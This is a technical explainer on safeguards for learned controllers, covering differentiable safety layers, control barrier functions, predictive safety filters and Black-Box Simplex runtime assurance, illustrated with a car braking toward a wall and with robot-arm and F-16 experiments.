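# Black-box constraint checkers and differentiable safety layers in learned control

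## What problem do safety layers and constraint checkers solve?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a car, it might read the speed and the distance to the next obstacle, then set the throttle and brakes. Engineers long designed controllers by hand from the equations of motion. In learned control, a training procedure produces the controller from data, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its commands produce good results. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, with applications from drone racing to tapering medication.

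A network that performs well on average can still output a command that sends a car into a wall. Engineers therefore often add a safeguard, a component that can change the network's commands before the machine executes them. Papers also use the terms "safety filter", "shield" and "safety layer", which overlap in meaning.

Safeguards for learned controllers range from differentiable safety layers to black-box checkers. A differentiable safety layer solves a small optimization problem to find the allowed command closest to the one the network produced, and it can also supply the derivative of the corrected command with respect to the original. A black-box checker only accepts or rejects a command, and after a rejection the machine follows a fallback such as a stored braking sequence. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a safety filter as a common addition to robots that run on vision-language-action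 models, very large models that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

### How a controller learns

In control theory, a machine's state is a list of numbers that, together with the next command, is enough to predict what the machine will do. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. The command is called an action, here an acceleration, and the rule that maps states to actions is called a policy. A constraint is a condition that states and actions must meet, for instance that the distance never falls below zero.

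In reinforcement learning, the learner finds good actions by trial and error rather than being shown them. At each step it takes an action, observes the next state and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and still and the cart is near the middle of its track. The learner occasionally takes a random action instead of the one it currently rates best. This exploration can uncover better behaviour, but it also means that a learner without a safeguard will eventually try something harmful.

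For continuous actions such as accelerations, most methods train two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates q(x, u), the total future reward to expect after taking action u in state x and following the policy from then on. Training moves the actor's weights θ, in many small steps of size α, in the direction that raises the expected total reward J:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The vector ∇J(θ) is the policy gradient, which the learner has to estimate from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard estimates. For a deterministic policy, which gives one action per state, the estimate multiplies the derivative of the action with respect to the weights by the derivative of the critic's value with respect to the action. If the critic's value rises with slightly harder braking, the update shifts the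 weights toward harder braking. For a stochastic policy, which draws its action from a probability distribution, the update raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. This update doesn't need the derivative of the critic's value.

On-policy training updates the policy only from experience that the current policy has just gathered, while off-policy training can also reuse experience from older policies or other sources. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safeguards fit less well with on-policy training because they can make the machine execute actions that the current policy did not choose.

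### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

The simplest way to train a controller to respect a constraint is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it violates the constraint. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) tried this before building their safety layer. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle, running 15,000 episodes at each of four penalty weights. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. Its best strategy was to rush to the target, collect the bonus and perhaps hit the obstacle, which only started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm collided less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often with a penalty of 200. Even when the penalty is well chosen, a controller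 trained this way has to violate the constraint to learn from the penalty.

A more principled variant of the penalty caps the expected cost of violations. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this still allows a rare catastrophe on an individual run. They trained a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks, both with walls and one also with pillars. A learner whose episode ended at every violation and a learner with an expected-cost cap both crashed repeatedly. A third learner had a safeguard that simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, before allowing the action. This learner committed no violations in five training runs on each task.

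Penalties are still useful. The violation counts in that experiment levelled off as training went on, so the learner did become safer. Penalties also need no model of the machine, which Krasowski and colleagues consider their main advantage where an unsafe action does no great damage. In a simulator, a crash only means a restart. A physical robot, or a car with people near it, needs a safeguard that works from the first training step.

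### Looking past the next state

A state can satisfy every constraint and still leave no way to avoid breaking one later. A naive safeguard, which allows any action whose predicted next state breaks no constraint, therefore intervenes too late in any system with inertia, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

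Take a car 5 m from a wall, moving toward it at 4 m/s. Its acceleration a can be anything from −2 to +2 m/s², and the controller picks a new value every 0.5 s. After one step the speed v′ and the remaining distance d′ are

v′ = 4 + 0.5a

d′ = 5 − (4 × 0.5 + ½ × a × 0.5²) = 3 − 0.125a

At full throttle (a = +2), the car ends the step 2.75 m from the wall, moving at 5 m/s. The naive safeguard would pass this action and all others in the range because none causes a collision during the step. But braking at 2 m/s² from speed v takes v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres, or 6.25 m here, so the car hits the wall at about 3.7 m/s even with its brakes fully on. Coasting also fails because it leaves the car 3 m from the wall when it needs 4 m to stop.

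So the condition to test after the step is d′ ≥ v′²/4. Substituting the two expressions gives

3 − 0.125a ≥ (4 + 0.5a)²/4 = 4 + a + 0.0625a²

and, after collecting terms and multiplying by 16,

a² + 18a + 16 ≤ 0.

The roots are −9 ± √65, or about −17.06 and −0.94. The car cannot brake harder than −2, so the safe accelerations run from −2 to about −0.94 m/s². At the upper end the car finishes the step at 3.53 m/s with 3.12 m left, exactly its braking distance. (The arithmetic assumes that the car moves as the equations predict, that the brakes act at once, and that they hold the car still once it has stopped, even partway through a step.)

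That interval is the safe action set for this state, which contains the actions that leave at least one way to stay safe from then on. Markgraf and colleagues give a similar definition, in which an action belongs to the set if some policy, applied from the next step onward, satisfies the constraints at all later times.

The calculation relies on the set of states where d ≥ v²/4. This set is control invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some allowed action keeps the system inside. For the car, full braking always works. Slowing from v to v′ at 2 m/s² takes (v² − v′²)/4 metres, so the spare distance d − v²/4 stays the same. Our car starts with 1 m to spare, so under full braking it would stop 1 m from the wall. Outside the set, no action can prevent a collision, so every guarantee of this kind assumes that the system starts inside.

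For the car, this is the largest control invariant set that avoids the wall, and Oh and colleagues define safe actions using the largest such set. That set can be very hard to find for a complicated machine, so many safeguards use a small set known to be safe, such as standing still, and search for a route into it. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that many robots can reach such a set by slowing down. A safeguard that uses a smaller set or a cautious test will reject some safe actions, an error that Krasowski and colleagues allow for in their definitions. Accepting an unsafe action would void the guarantee.

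It also matters whether the safe action set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The interval from −2 to −0.94 is convex. Suppose the car can steer, and a post stands in the middle of the road. The safe steering angles do not form a convex set, because swerving left or right is safe but the average of the two goes straight into the post. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one closest point in the set. A car heading straight for the post instead has two equally close corrections and no rule for picking one. Markgraf and colleagues therefore assume convexity. They call the assumption mild because designers commonly replace the true safe set with a convex part of it anyway.

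### Three choices inside one contrast

The contrast between differentiable layers and black-box checkers runs together three design decisions that an engineer can make largely separately.

Safeguards differ in how much information they have about the constraint. Some have a formula, which for the car is a² + 18a + 16 ≤ 0 together with the limits on a. A solver can evaluate the formula at any point, measure how badly an action violates it, and follow its slope to the border. Others have only a yes-or-no check, which Krasowski and colleagues write as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if action a has been verified as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A simulator that applies the proposed acceleration for half a second and then brakes would return 1 for −1.5 and 0 for −0.5, without showing that the border lies at −0.94.

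The designer must also decide what to execute when the policy's action is unsafe. If the policy outputs +1, projection substitutes the closest safe action, −0.94. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not be close, such as full braking at −2 or a random draw from the safe interval. Projection is usually used with formulas and replacement with yes-or-no checks, but neither pairing is required. A designer who has the formula can use it only to detect a violation and then brake. A yes-or-no check can also be used to approximate projection. Since −2 passes and +1 fails, ten rounds of testing the midpoint between the latest passing and failing actions locate the border to within 0.003 m/s². This method depends on the car having a single action dimension and an unbroken safe interval.

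*Physical AI* (2026) splits a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates commands, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces unsafe ones. The split does not address whether gradients pass through the correction, a third decision that arises only in training.

Markgraf and colleagues distinguish between putting the safeguard in the environment and putting it in the policy. In the environment, the correction is part of the dynamics the learner is trained on. If the learner outputs +1 and the car instead brakes at −0.94, the learner receives only the resulting state and reward. In the policy, the correction is the last layer of the actor, so the policy gradient for a deterministic policy gains a factor, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one.

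A projection can be used as a black box or as a differentiable layer. The solver returns the same −0.94 whether or not anyone computes its derivative, so Markgraf and colleagues could compare the two arrangements using an identical projection. OptLayer has features of both. Pham and colleagues made the layer fully differentiable, with future end-to-end training in mind, but their own training updates used the proposed and corrected actions as data and sent no gradient through the layer.

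The main designs include shields and the predictive safety filter. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields as mechanisms that compute the permitted actions from a formal model and block the rest. The predictive safety filter searches for the smallest change to an action that still leaves a planned route to a known safe set.

| Design | Constraint | Unsafe action | Gradient through the correction |
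|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in the policy (Markgraf and colleagues) | Formula | Projected | Yes |
| Projection in the environment (Markgraf and colleagues) | Formula | Projected | No |
| OptLayer (Pham and colleagues) | Formula | Projected | Available, unused in the published training |
| Predictive safety filter (Schoellig and colleagues) | Formula, including a model of the motion | Projected | Optional |
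| Simulation-based filter (Oh and colleagues) | Yes or no | Replaced by the fallback policy's action | No |
| Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood and colleagues) | Yes or no | Replaced by a stored command sequence | No |
| Shield placed after the learner (*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) | Yes or no for each action | Replaced by a permitted action | No |

Nearly all of these safeguards switch abruptly between leaving safe actions unchanged and overriding unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) finds that most published filters work this way, whether they project unsafe actions or replace them, and notes that researchers have done little work on the switching itself.

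A yes-or-no constraint check does not provide a useful gradient. Its output is constant on each side of the safe set's boundary and jumps at the boundary, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. A fallback action that depends only on the state has the same problem, because a small change to the proposed action does not change the fallback. A projected action with two or more dimensions can still move along the boundary as the proposed action changes, and a differentiable safety layer can pass the derivative of that movement back to the learner.

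## How does a differentiable safety layer work?

A differentiable safety layer builds and solves a new optimization problem at every time step because the limits on the action can change with the state. Pham and colleagues explain in detail how their design, OptLayer, does this for an industrial robot arm.

### Finding the closest allowed action

Call the proposed action p and the executed action a. Both are lists of numbers, one for each motor. Pham and colleagues find a by solving

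minimize ½‖a − p‖² subject to Ga ≤ b.

The layer minimizes half the squared distance between the two actions. Each row of the matrix G gives weights for the entries of a, and the weighted sum may not exceed the matching entry of b. This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear. The allowed actions form a convex set with flat sides, so the closest one is unique whenever the set isn't empty.

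Take again the car 5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s. The safety condition on its acceleration, a² + 18a + 16 ≤ 0, is not linear, but with a single action dimension it just sets an upper and a lower bound. Together with the limits of the engine and brakes, it leaves two rows:

a ≤ −0.94

−a ≤ 2

If the policy proposes +1, the program minimizes ½(a − 1)² over the interval from −2 to −0.94. The solution is −0.94, the point in the interval nearest to +1.

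The robot arm takes more work. It has six joints, and every 0.1 s the policy outputs the angle each joint should turn before the next step. Speed limits give rows that never change. For example, a joint limited to 1 radian per second may turn at most 0.1 radians in one step. The rows for position limits depend on the state. If the same joint is 0.04 radians from its mechanical stop, the row for that step is a ≤ 0.04.

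Torque, the twisting force that a motor supplies, requires a model of the arm. Pham and colleagues estimate the joint accelerations from the current joint velocities ω and the step length ΔT, and then apply the equations of motion:

torque = M(a/ΔT² − ω/ΔT) + c

The matrix M describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current pose, and c accounts for gravity and the forces that the motion creates. Neither depends on a, so the torque is linear in a and its limits can be written as rows of G. A robotics library computes M and c at each step, and the simulator adds them to the state.

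For collisions, the layer uses the distance D between a part of the arm and the nearest obstacle. Once D drops below an influence distance D_far, the layer switches on a row that limits how fast D may shrink:

rate of change of D ≥ −k(D − D_stop)/(D_far − D_stop)

Suppose k is 0.5 m/s, the security distance D_stop is 5 cm and D_far is 25 cm. At 15 cm, the arm may approach the obstacle at up to 0.25 m/s. At 5 cm it may not approach at all, and at 3 cm it must back away at 0.05 m/s or faster. The rate of change of D is a linear function of the joint velocities, so this limit also takes one row.

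Pham and colleagues solve the program with an interior-point method, which starts from a rough guess and repeatedly solves a system of linear equations to find a step toward the optimum. Their programs typically converged in about five iterations, but the layer always runs ten, because training handles many states in parallel and all of them must go through the same operations. For the same reason, when an obstacle is out of range, the layer replaces that obstacle's collision row with a copy of another row, which keeps every program the same size.

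### Differentiating the solution

Sending a gradient through the layer requires computing how the corrected action would change if the proposal changed slightly. The solution of a quadratic program generally has no formula to differentiate, so *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) differentiates the conditions that the solution must satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation.

For the projection, write nᵢ for row i of G. The solution satisfies

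a − p + Gᵀλ = 0

λᵢ(nᵢ·a − bᵢ) = 0 for every row i

together with nᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ and λᵢ ≥ 0. The number λᵢ measures how hard limit i pushes the action away from the proposal, and it is zero for any limit that the action does not touch. For the car, the upper bound has λ = 1.94 and the lower bound has λ = 0. The first condition then reads −0.94 − 1 + 1.94 = 0.

Now change the proposal by a small amount dp and the bounds by db. The solution must change in a way that keeps the conditions true:

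da + Gᵀdλ = dp

λᵢ(nᵢ·da − dbᵢ) + (nᵢ·a − bᵢ)dλᵢ = 0

These equations are linear in the unknowns da and dλ, so a computer can solve them directly. For each limit that pushes on the action, they reduce to nᵢ·da = dbᵢ, which keeps the action on that limit's boundary. For each limit the action does not touch, they reduce to dλᵢ = 0, so that limit still has no effect on the action.

For the car this gives da = db, so the corrected acceleration changes by the same amount as the bound, and a small change in the proposal has no effect. The car brakes at −0.94 whether the policy outputs +1 or +1.1. The policy therefore receives no gradient through the layer. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) identified this as a general problem of projection.

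The derivative with respect to the bound is still available. Solving the braking condition for any distance d and speed v gives

b = −(2v + 1) + √(16d − 4v + 1),

so at 5 m and 4 m/s, an extra 10 cm of distance raises the highest safe acceleration by about 0.1 m/s². Derivatives of this kind matter when a network has to learn the limits themselves. Amos and Kolter trained a layer on 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles and their solutions, and it learned most of the rules from the examples alone.

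With two or more action dimensions, part of the derivative with respect to the proposal usually survives. Suppose that two motors share a power supply, so that a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, and that the policy proposes (1.0, 0.6). The total is 0.6 too high. Projection takes 0.3 from each motor and returns (0.7, 0.3). If the policy raises its first number to 1.1, the result becomes (0.75, 0.25). In general, when a single limit n pushes on the action and the bounds stay fixed, the equations give

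da = (I − nnᵀ/nᵀn) dp.

For n = (1, 1), this matrix has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. It removes the part of a change perpendicular to the boundary and keeps the part parallel to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) extends this result to the policy gradient, showing that the correct gradient for a projected policy is the original policy's gradient with the directions that would cross an active limit removed.

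Training needs only the product of the matrix with the gradient from the critic. Amos and Kolter compute this product by solving one more linear system. The slow part of solving that system is factorizing its matrix, and the interior-point method has already factorized an almost identical one, so the backward pass takes very little extra time.

The derivative does not exist everywhere. For the car, it does not exist at a proposal of exactly −0.94, because a slightly lower proposal would change the result and a slightly higher one would not. Amos and Kolter proved that such points form a set of measure zero, so in practice training will hardly ever land on one. When it does, the software from *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) substitutes a least-squares estimate.

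That software, cvxpylayers, extended the technique from quadratic programs to a much larger class of convex problems. This class includes problems that cap the overall length of a force vector, which would take infinitely many linear constraints to express exactly. The user writes the problem in something close to ordinary mathematical notation, and the software translates it into a standard form, solves it and translates the solution back. Both translations are linear apart from a constant, so their derivatives are simple, and implicit differentiation supplies the derivative of the solving step.

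OptLayer's solver is instead a chain of differentiable TensorFlow operations, so a program could get the derivative by applying the chain rule through all ten iterations. Agrawal and colleagues object that such methods need separate work for each solver and only approximate the derivative.

### The robot-arm experiment

In their main simulated test, Pham and colleagues trained a UR5 arm with a gripper to reach a target without hitting a floating obstacle, its surroundings or itself. The layer enforced 56 constraints, of which 36 were upper and lower limits on the position, speed and torque of each of six joints, and 20 were for collisions. Each training run lasted 7,000 episodes of up to 100 steps.

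Pham and colleagues used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an on-policy algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They compared four ways of supplying it with data. One subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with how far the proposal exceeds the limits. For the car's proposal of +1, this penalty would be 1.94.

| Executed action | Action given to the learner | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Time to 700 |
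|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proposal | Raw proposal | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Raw proposal | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | Never | Never |
| Corrected | Raw proposal with penalty, then corrected | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm did not collide in any run that used the layer. Without the layer, it learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions reliably.

The layer alone did not make learning faster. The protected learner needed fewer episodes than the unprotected one (4,950 versus 5,350) but more steps (about 495,000 versus about 471,000), because collisions cut the unprotected learner's episodes short, to 88 steps on average.

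The combined strategy needed only about 325,000 steps. But it also updated the network twice on each batch of data, and Pham and colleagues didn't test the penalty without the second update. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty rather than from the corrected actions or the extra update.

Learning from corrections alone probably failed because TRPO, which compares how likely the new and old policies are to take each recorded action, assumes that the old policy chose those actions. Pham and colleagues suspect that the early corrections were too far from anything the policy would have chosen.

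The next experiments used a physical arm. The policy trained without the layer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over. With the layer and the combined strategy, the arm went around the balloon. When someone moved an obstacle toward the arm, the collision constraints made it back away. The arm also learned a simpler reaching task from scratch, with a cake as the obstacle, and did not touch the cake in six hours of training.

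### OptLayer's reputation

OptLayer has a reputation as an early example of training through a differentiable safety layer. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the methods that multiply the actor's gradient by the derivative of the projection. Lin and colleagues cite it for the same approach. Markgraf and colleagues use it as their example of a safeguard in the policy, although they describe its two-step update correctly.

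In all four of the OptLayer paper's training strategies, TRPO receives records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the state's value. It treats the recorded action as fixed and calculates how that action's probability depends on the network's weights, so training does not differentiate through the quadratic program. Pham and colleagues note that learning from raw proposals amounts to treating the layer as part of the environment.

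The experiment is good evidence that a quadratic program can keep a learning robot arm from colliding, and some evidence that penalties and corrected actions help the arm learn. It doesn't show whether passing a gradient through the layer helps, because an ordinary solver without derivatives could have produced the same results.

### Learning the constraint from data

Pham and colleagues took the joint limits from the manufacturer's files and built the collision shapes by hand. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the constraint from recorded data instead. They assumed that sensors report a safety signal c, such as the temperature in a data centre, which has to stay below a limit C. Their model of the signal after the next step is

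c + n(x)·a,

where a small neural network computes the vector n(x) from the state x. They fitted this network once, before reinforcement learning began, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The requirement that the predicted signal stay below C is then one linear row of a quadratic program.

If at most one limit pushes on the action at a time, the program has an exact solution that needs no iterations:

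λ = max(0, (n·p + c − C)/(n·n))

a = p − λn

With several signals, the layer computes λ for each and applies the correction for the signal with the largest λ. For the two motors that share a power supply, n is (1, 1), c is 0 and C is 1. This gives λ = 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the same corrected action as before, (0.7, 0.3). The calculation takes three lines of code and is differentiable almost everywhere.

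Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a bounded region. Over ten training runs per task, the learner with the layer never left the region. Learners with a reward penalty near the walls left it often, at all six margin widths tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the layer found a working policy.

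The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes used to fit the model, some of which could end in a violation. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues set the limits a little inside the real walls to leave room for inertia. The model also has no term for changes that happen without an action. If a car is coasting toward a wall at 4 m/s, the model would predict no change in distance, although the distance falls by 2 m in half a second. Krasowski and colleagues class the method among those with probabilistic guarantees, which can occasionally miss an unsafe action.

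### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions replace the hand-set margin with a condition that tightens as the system approaches danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the method. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The system stays in the set if every action satisfies

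ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as multiplication by a positive constant γ. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside, the condition requires h to rise again.

The method applies to systems that follow ẋ = f(x) + g(x)a, in which the action enters linearly even if the state does not. The condition then becomes

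L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)a ≥ −α(h(x)).

The term L_f h(x) is the rate at which h would change with no action, and L_g h(x) is the effect of each unit of action on that rate. Both can be computed from the state, so the condition is another linear constraint on the action. The safeguard again solves a quadratic program to find the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies this constraint.

For the car, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/4, the distance that would remain after full braking. The distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate a, so ḣ = −v − va/2. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

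a ≤ −2 + 2γh/v.

At 5 m and 4 m/s, h is 1 m. Setting γ = 1 gives an upper limit of −1.5 m/s², and γ = 2 gives −1 m/s². A larger γ leaves the policy more freedom, but the theory assumes that the safeguard corrects the action continuously, and this car holds each action for half a second. Once γ exceeds about 2.1, the condition allows accelerations above −0.94 m/s², and if the car holds one of these for half a second, it can no longer stop in time.

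Choosing h is the hard part. For the car, h cannot simply be the distance d, because the rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The condition would therefore not restrict the action. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints on robots have this problem. One remedy is to keep differentiating h until the action appears and to put a condition on that higher derivative.

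Another remedy is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define h(x) as the lowest safety margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre in state x. If the margin is distance and the manoeuvre is full braking, h(x) = d − v²/4. For a complicated machine, a simulation can estimate h, but the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h. Ames and colleagues warn that this gradient becomes difficult to estimate as the number of dimensions grows.

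OptLayer's collision rule has the same form, with h = D − D_stop and γ = k/(D_far − D_stop). Distance can serve as the basis for h because the arm's actions set its joint velocities, which directly affect the rate of change of the distance. The torque limits can still conflict with the rule, in which case the program has no solution.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for h by planning an escape at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, optimize over a whole sequence of N actions, a₀ to a_{N−1}:

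minimize ‖a₀ − p‖

subject to

- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k) at every step, starting from the current state
- every planned state and action within its limits
- x_N in a terminal safe set.

The terminal safe set is a region where engineers already know how to keep the system safe. The machine executes only a₀, and the filter replans at the next step. If some plan can start with the proposed action, the minimum distance is zero and the proposal passes unchanged.

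For the car, the terminal set can be standing still in front of the wall. With five half-second steps, the filter changes +1 to −0.94, as the projection did. With four steps, only full braking stops the car before the plan ends, so the filter returns −2. With three steps, it finds no plan, although the car is in a safe state. A longer horizon avoids this unnecessary caution but adds variables for the solver to handle at every step.

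The constraints include the equations of motion. If these are nonlinear, the program is generally not convex, so a solver may return a plan that is the best only among similar plans. Implicit differentiation can still supply a derivative, but it describes only how that plan changes.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for an uncertain model. They surround the planned path with a tube that contains the real path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with each step into the future, so the limits on the plan tighten. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting, starting from little data about how it moves. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) added a recovery program that has a solution even when the filter's own program has none. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural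 Network Dynamics* (2026) covers the case where the model of the motion is itself a neural network.

The 2018 filter already protects against a failed search in a simpler way. If it finds no new plan over the full horizon, it plans again with a horizon that ends when the last successful plan would have ended. When the model is exact, the unused part of that plan is still valid, so the shorter planning problem always has a solution. If the full search keeps failing, the system follows these shorter plans into the terminal set, where a controller designed for that region takes over.

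## How does a black-box checker with a fallback work?

Black-box checkers with fallbacks belong to a branch of engineering called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes the shielding of reinforcement learners in this field.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and is unrelated to the simplex method of linear programming. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe its three parts in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. An advanced controller that performs well but has not been verified normally runs the machine. Engineers have certified in advance that a second, lower-performing baseline controller keeps the machine inside a safe region. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller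 if the machine could otherwise leave the safe region before the next check.

For the car heading toward a wall, the advanced controller is the learned policy and the baseline controller is full braking. A common rule for when to switch is to simulate the untrusted controller for a fixed time and switch to the baseline if the simulation predicts a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule is unsafe. Suppose the car is 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s and the policy coasts. After one second the car would still be 1 m from the wall, so a one-second simulation predicts no collision. After half a second of coasting, the car is 3 m away and the simulation does predict a collision. The checker switches to full braking, but stopping takes 4 m, so the car hits the wall at 2 m/s.

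The switch has to happen while the machine is still in a recoverable state, where the baseline controller can keep it safe. Mehmood and colleagues note that for linear systems with linear constraints, an engineer can compute a baseline controller and a switching rule together by solving a matrix inequality. Nonlinear systems have no such direct method.

A machine with several controllers may also need to switch more than one of them at once. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a small rover. When its battery runs low, the mission planner's baseline controller sends the rover back to the last power station. The rover has enough energy for the trip only if the navigation system also switches to its own baseline controller.

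### The Black-Box Simplex algorithm

Mehmood and colleagues removed the need for a certified baseline controller. Their baseline controller can be a neural network or an optimizer that sometimes fails, because the decision module checks every plan before using it.

The check looks for a permanently safe command sequence. From a given state, a sequence has this property if the machine meets all its constraints while it executes the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. The decision module always keeps one such sequence in storage. Each time step then runs as follows:

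1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends the proposal into a candidate sequence that begins with the proposed command.
3. The decision module checks whether the candidate is permanently safe. If the model is deterministic, a simulation is enough. If it is uncertain, the module uses reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the machine could reach.
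4. If the candidate passes, it replaces the stored sequence. If it fails, or the check runs out of time, the old sequence stays.
5. The machine executes the first command in storage. The decision module then deletes that command, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car is again 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, with the single command −2 m/s² in storage. The policy proposes +1, so the candidate is that command followed by full braking. In the simulation, the car is 2.88 m from the wall after half a second, moving at 4.5 m/s, and needs 5.06 m to stop. The decision module rejects the candidate and the car brakes at −2, which leaves it 3.25 m from the wall at 3 m/s. If the policy now proposes −1, the candidate would leave the car at 1.88 m and 2.5 m/s, with a braking distance of 1.56 m. The module accepts this candidate, so the policy regains control after one step of braking.

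An untrusted controller might also get stuck in an endless loop and propose nothing. Mehmood and colleagues suggest setting a time limit, after which a default sequence is used. They also suggest separate hardware, so that a crash in one controller cannot stop the decision module.

### The safety and transparency theorems

The safety theorem assumes that the decision module starts with a sequence that is permanently safe from the initial state, and that it never accepts any candidate that isn't permanently safe. If both assumptions hold, the machine meets its constraints at every step, whatever the two controllers output.

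The proof shows by induction on the time step that the stored sequence is always permanently safe from the current state. At step 0 this holds by assumption. Suppose it holds at step i. The decision module either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with a candidate that passed the check, so the resulting sequence is permanently safe. The machine executes the first command and reaches a new state. By the definition of permanent safety, the remaining commands are permanently safe from that state, so the claim holds at step i + 1. A state with a permanently safe sequence also meets the constraints, so the machine meets them at every step.

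A decision module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a transparency theorem, which gives conditions under which the advanced controller's command is executed at every step:

- every command it proposes leads to a state from which some permanently safe sequence exists
- the baseline controller finds a permanently safe sequence starting with the proposed command whenever there is one
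- the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Under these conditions a safe candidate always exists, the baseline controller always finds one, and the decision module always accepts it. Real components are less reliable. For example, the optimizer in the robot study below is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

Miller and colleagues say Black-Box Simplex is safe only if the baseline controller can recover from every safe state. The induction does not use that condition, but it does require the decision module to judge safety over an unlimited future. A simulation covers only a finite time, so the check also needs an argument about what happens after the simulation ends. That argument is trivial for a parked car but can fail for machines that keep moving.

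### Robots and fighter aircraft

In their first case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots that start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 and have to swap sides while staying at least 1.7 apart. Both controllers use an optimizer to plan the robots' accelerations. The advanced controller steers the robots toward their targets, and the baseline controller steers them out of the circle. To make both controllers unreliable, Mehmood and colleagues stopped the optimizer early.

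With seven robots, the baseline controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored sequence moved the robots apart. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten candidates. All 12 robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724.

After the last command, the robots coast in straight lines, and the decision module accepts a plan only if those lines never cross. But a robot can pass just behind a slower one and come closer than 1.7 without their lines crossing. Although this did not happen in the simulations, the assumption that the checker is correct fails in such a case.

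The second study used groups of simulated F-16s, again starting on a circle and heading for the centre at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller flies every aircraft straight across. The baseline controller is a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks advise turns in response to one other aircraft at a time, and Mehmood and colleagues extended them to larger groups. The initial stored sequence has all aircraft flying in clockwise circles forever. A candidate passes if the aircraft keep their distance throughout, stay within the limits of the flight model, and end nearly level, with every pair moving apart for several seconds.

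| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Closest approach, original avoidance system | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex with a 1,500 ft limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

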